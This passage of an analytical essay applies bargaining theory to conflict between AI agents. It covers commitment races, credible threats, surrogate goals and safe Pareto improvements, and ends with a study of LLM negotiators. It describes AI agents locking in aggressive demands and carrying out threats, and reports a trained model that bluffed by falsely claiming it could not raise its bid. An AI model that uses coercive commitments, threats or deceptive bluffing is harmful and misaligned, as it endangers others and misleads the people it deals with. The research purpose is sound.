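The most direct test is an experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*. Pairs of bargainers made opening demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, each could then concede at any moment but could not change their demand. In some sessions, participants didn't know whether their opponent was another participant or a computer that insisted on a fixed demand. In a control treatment, the opponent was always another participant.

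In Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's experiment, participants made the computer's demand more often when they might be facing a computer. This supports the theory's central idea that people imitate obstinate types when such types may be present. The experiment also found signs of the complementary types in Abreu and Sethi's theory, whose demands fit with those of the obstinate types.

The size of the effects fits the model less well. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, many participants asked for an equal split instead of copying the computer, and agreement took longer than the model predicts. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser add that demands were more aggressive overall than in the theoretical benchmark, which they take as a sign that some participants were themselves obstinate. If so, the experiment is a weaker test of the exact predictions than it seems, because the experimenters could control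 the number of obstinate computers but not the number of obstinate people.

Older experiments suggest where such people get their demands. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf in which pairs of people bargained over each person's chance of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always split the chances equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75 percent chance for the person with the smaller prize, which equalised their expected winnings. Each division is fair in an obvious sense. If people are stubborn mainly about divisions they consider fair, there may be only one or two obstinate demands in a given negotiation. That is closer to Abreu and Sethi's short lists than to the rich set of demands used to derive the limit shares.

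A later experiment added outside options to Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's design. As Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts, participants copied the computer's aggressive demands less often. But Fanning and Wolitzky report that participants walked away too often, so bargaining was no more efficient than before.

Field evidence on delay also counts against treating obstinacy as negligible. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite data from eBay's Best Offer platform, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement and many end without a deal. They therefore assume a fixed, non-negligible probability of obstinacy, and study the limit as it approaches zero only as a special case. The data don't show that obstinacy is the cause, since a buyer and seller may also fail to agree because the item is worth more to the seller.

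## Commitment races and threats between AI agents

In the models so far, bargainers are either obstinate by accident or pretending to be obstinate. A computer program might be able to make itself obstinate on purpose, for instance by altering its own code, and prove to others that it has. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that this ability could lead AI agents into wars that none of them wants.

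The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, however unfair, if it expects resisting to turn out worse, and it threatens others whenever they are likely to give in. An agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to one that commits later. Kokotajlo's model case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent wants to be first, so each commits before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. The order in which they commit matters less than which agent learns of the other's commitment while it can still adapt. If neither does, both drivers may throw out their steering wheels and crash.

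*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) gives payoffs for the game of Chicken, in which going straight stands for committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets a demand. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each goes straight with probability 0.1, so they crash one time in a hundred.

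Even agents that only want to be treated fairly can end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but one regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The two solutions often agree, but suppose that one AI has no use for more than half of a resource. The Nash solution gives it half, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it a third and the other AI two thirds, because the most it could get is half of what the other could. If each AI holds to the rule that favours it, one demands half and the other two thirds, which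 together exceed the whole resource.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which also published Clifton's agenda, gives a simpler example in a research agenda from April 2026. Each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. An AI could try to avoid this by promising to drop its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible commitment, but it may expect an opponent who knows of this promise to exploit it by demanding a lot. Abreu and Gul's bargainers hide their flexibility for much the same reason.

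### Obstinacy that agents choose

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides such encounters into two phases. In the first, each agent can bind itself to constraints, such as never accepting less than 50 percent, or spend time thinking and developing better ways to commit. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has done. An agent might close them to show that the other's early commitment can't influence it, though the other may be doing the same. The second phase begins once each agent knows which bargaining procedure binds the other. They then either make compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible demands and fall back on their outside options, which may include fighting.

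DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. The model does not assume an equilibrium, so each agent may be badly wrong about what the other will commit to. Abreu and Gul make nearly the opposite assumptions. In their model, obstinacy is given rather than chosen, hidden from the other side and mostly feigned, and the players are in equilibrium. Kambe's model is closer to a commitment race, because bargainers choose a demand and may then become unable to abandon it, but it too assumes an equilibrium.

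This distance may explain why writers on AI conflict hardly use Abreu and Gul's paper. Clifton's agenda does not list it, and neither Kokotajlo nor DiGiovanni mentions it. Two AI-related papers from 2025 do cite it, though neither is mainly about conflict between AIs. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), an economics paper, lists it in its references alongside work on delegating decisions to AI. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite it for the point that reputations can sustain wasteful delay in bargaining. They propose that AI agents could avoid such delay by running in secure hardware that proves to outsiders that it has deleted certain information. They argue that an agent that has credibly forgotten past offers can't sustain a threat based on reputation. In Abreu and Gul's model, however, a player's reputation is what her opponent believes after watching her hold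 out, so the opponent would have to forget.

Which set of assumptions fits AI agents better depends on how well they can inspect each other. Kokotajlo considers agents that bargain without communicating, by reasoning about one another's decision procedures. Because many others are in effect observing an agent's thoughts, Kokotajlo writes, "bluffing is impossible". *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reasons to expect less transparency, at least at first. If advanced systems are trained roughly as they are now, they may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and they would lack the shared evolutionary history that helps people judge each other's honesty. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. On that account, feigned obstinacy would become a problem before commitment races do.

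### What verification changes

Neither Abreu and Gul nor the work on commitment races examines what would happen if bargainers in a war of attrition became able to check each other's types. The effect can be estimated from the earlier example of an even match, in which each side demands 0.6 and has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate. Obstinate players do slightly worse than rational ones in that example, so without verification nobody would gain by secretly becoming obstinate.

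If types are verified at the start, two rational players have no reason to pretend to be obstinate. Suppose they split the surplus evenly when they meet, which happens 98 percent of the time. The expected loss then falls from 0.2 to 0.0001, the chance that both players are truly obstinate. But a player who visibly binds itself to demanding 0.6 now gets 0.6 from a flexible opponent instead of 0.5, so verification replaces the incentive to pretend with an incentive to commit. The player also has little reason to stop at 0.6, since a flexible opponent facing a verified commitment to 0.9 does better to accept 0.1 than to get nothing.

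If verification were instant, whoever committed first would win and no surplus would be lost. When verification takes time, both AIs may commit before either can see the other's commitment. If they commit at independent random times within a ten-day period and verification takes one day, the chance of this is 19 percent. If the race leads both to commit on the first day, the chance is far higher.

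At the extreme, each side must choose whether to commit without seeing the other's choice. Suppose a side committed to 0.6 gets 0.6 from a flexible side, which keeps 0.4. Two flexible sides get 0.5 each, and two committed sides get nothing. If the other side commits with probability q, the expected payoff is 0.6(1 − q) from committing and 0.4q + 0.5(1 − q) from staying flexible. The two are equal when q is 0.2. In this mixed equilibrium, each side commits 20 percent of the time, so both commit in 4 percent of cases, and each side's expected payoff is 0.48.

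For a general demand α, the same calculation gives q = 2α − 1 and a total expected loss of (2α − 1)², compared with about 2α − 1 in the war of attrition between equally matched players. When each side demands 0.6, open commitment therefore wastes less than feigned obstinacy, with a loss of 0.04 against 0.2. However, all of that loss comes from deadlock, which is 400 times as likely as in the war of attrition, where almost all of the loss comes from delay.

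That matters if deadlock can be worse than getting nothing. Suppose that when both sides commit, each loses 9.5 times the surplus, as it might in a destructive war. In the new mixed equilibrium, each side commits with probability 0.01, so war has a probability of one in 10,000. The total expected loss drops to 0.002 of the surplus, because fear of war deters commitment enough to outweigh the greater damage. But this requires both sides to get the probabilities right. If they still committed with probability 0.2, as they did when deadlock merely left them with nothing, each would expect 0.10 of the surplus, down from 0.48 in that earlier case. DiGiovanni's decision to drop the assumption of equilibrium is therefore most important where conflict is most destructive. Agents that have never met and can't take back a commitment have little chance to learn the right probability from experience.

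Greater transparency could help or hurt. Clifton notes that a country that watches its rival closely can detect work on a doomsday device before it is finished. But he also notes that a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it. Macé and colleagues make a similar point about AIs that can verify each other's algorithms in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Verification makes aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, but it does the same for cooperative ones.

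### Threats

In Abreu and Gul's model, the least a bargainer can get is 0, which is what she would have had without meeting the other side. A threatener can leave its target worse off than that. In Clifton's example, both sides get 0 if there is no threat. If the target gives in to a threat, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

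Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing, so a target who expects a rational response can ignore it. Commitment removes this protection, and a committed threatener has a reason to make the threat whenever the probability of refusal is below five sevenths, or about 71 percent. A target with a firm enough reputation for refusing will therefore face no threats, but one whose reputation falls just short may often refuse and have the threat carried out.

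The bargaining model can describe part of this. Once a committed threat exists, both sides prefer a payment to the threat being carried out, the target by 5 and the threatener by 7. Each might then pretend to be immovable and wait for the other to back down. But the model leaves out the earlier decision to create the danger and the threatener's choice of how much harm to threaten. It also describes a dispute over a surplus, where both sides can gain from having met, whereas the target of a threat gains nothing.

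### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

Much of CLR's recent work concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents keep making the demands they would have made anyway and change only what happens when those demands are incompatible, so they don't have to agree on what is fair.

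One proposal is Tobias Baumann's surrogate goal. The target delegates its decisions to a representative that also cares about an outcome that does the target no real harm. The representative responds to a threat against this goal exactly as the target would respond to a real one. In Clifton's version, the threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal, instead of 2 for a real threat, so it has a slight reason to target the surrogate goal. If the target refuses one threat in five, its expected loss is 6 in the original game and only 4 with the surrogate goal, while the threatener's expected gain rises from 3.6 to 3.62.

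The scheme fails if the representative treats the surrogate goal as unimportant. If the representative always refused, the threatener would lose 1.9 each time and would go back to threatening what the target really cares about. The threatener also has to believe that the representative cares about the surrogate goal. Clifton lists this credibility as an open problem, since outsiders are unlikely to be able to identify an advanced AI system's goals easily.

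The same principle applies to simulated conflict. Clifton borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory and agree on each side's chance of winning a war. They can avoid the losses of war by letting a trusted simulation decide who gets the territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 to each, the stronger country would win 80 percent of the time, and each side would lose 0.3 by fighting. In a real war the weaker country would expect 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, so it surrenders and the stronger one gets everything. If a simulation without those losses replaced the war, the weaker country would take its 20 percent chance rather than surrender, and the stronger one's expected share would fall to 0.8. The stronger country therefore has no reason to accept a simulation unless the weaker one still surrenders whenever it would have surrendered rather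 than fight a real war.

This condition matters in the commitment game. When each side would lose 9.5 in a clash, each commits with probability 0.01 and the expected loss is 0.002. If the two sides agree that a clash will leave them with nothing instead, and they still commit with probability 0.01, the expected loss falls to 0.0001. But if each side commits with probability 0.2 because a clash is now less harmful, the expected loss rises to 0.04, twenty times the original loss.

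Agents may also raise their demands in advance because they expect an agreement to soften any conflict. CLR considers two conditions that would rule this out. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the agreement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and requires the demand the agent would have made had it known from the start that its counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 had it known its counterpart would stay out, meets the first condition but not the second. CLR has not settled which condition a counterpart would have reason to insist on.

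DiGiovanni expects that adding private information would not change which interventions look most promising, and names safe Pareto improvements as an example. Abreu and Gul's model gives some reason to doubt this, although neither they nor DiGiovanni discuss the connection. In a war of attrition, making delay less harmful does not reduce the loss if the players wait longer, as the rescaling of discount rates showed. The loss would shrink only if they kept conceding as quickly as before. Although a counterpart can check a demand of 60 percent, it can't check a concession date that a player has picked at random and kept secret. If the players were transparent enough to reveal such dates, they could also see who was really obstinate, so the problem of feigned obstinacy would not arise.

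### Whether advanced AIs will solve the problem themselves

One objection is that an AI clever enough to start such a war would also be clever enough to avoid it. An April 2025 post that linked to Kokotajlo's called commitment races a technical problem that superintelligent AI can easily solve. CLR partly agrees. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because earlier AIs or the people who direct them may already have made crude commitments that rule such agreements out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could no longer get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

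Kokotajlo replies that intelligence does not remove the incentive to hurry. Agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, adds that agents with different ideas of fairness can't just pick a common one, because any choice will favour one side. They would have to bargain over that choice too, and so on without end. Torges accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to agree on a standard through discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

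These replies are more convincing about early agents than about mature ones. Two superintelligent agents that have made no commitments might well find a way to avoid a commitment race. CLR's case depends on the possibility that something less capable will already have made the important commitments.

### Language models and stubborn sellers

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how current AI systems deal with an opponent who won't concede. The researchers trained a mid-sized language model to buy products from a seller played by another model. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was the fraction it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

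In one test, the researchers instructed the seller to be stubborn and refuse nearly all offers. The reward for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.40 against an ordinary seller to about zero, and the trained model's fell from 0.77 to 0.12. When GPT-5.4 did reach a deal, it captured less than 2 percent of the gap on average. Abreu and Gul would predict such concessions from a buyer who is sure that the seller is obstinate. But the experiment doesn't test their war of attrition, because the reward did not shrink with delay and the seller was following instructions.

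Training produced a period of deadlock. The buyer learned to open with lower and lower bids until sellers regularly walked away, and then learned to moderate its bids. It could learn this because it lost only that round's reward when a negotiation failed, and another round began straight away. Two agents that had locked themselves into a war would not have another round in which to apply what they learned.

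The trained buyer also learned to pretend to be firm. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56 but opened at $10, raised its bid to $25 and then to $30, and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted. In Abreu and Gul's model, the first increase would already have shown that the buyer was not an obstinate type.
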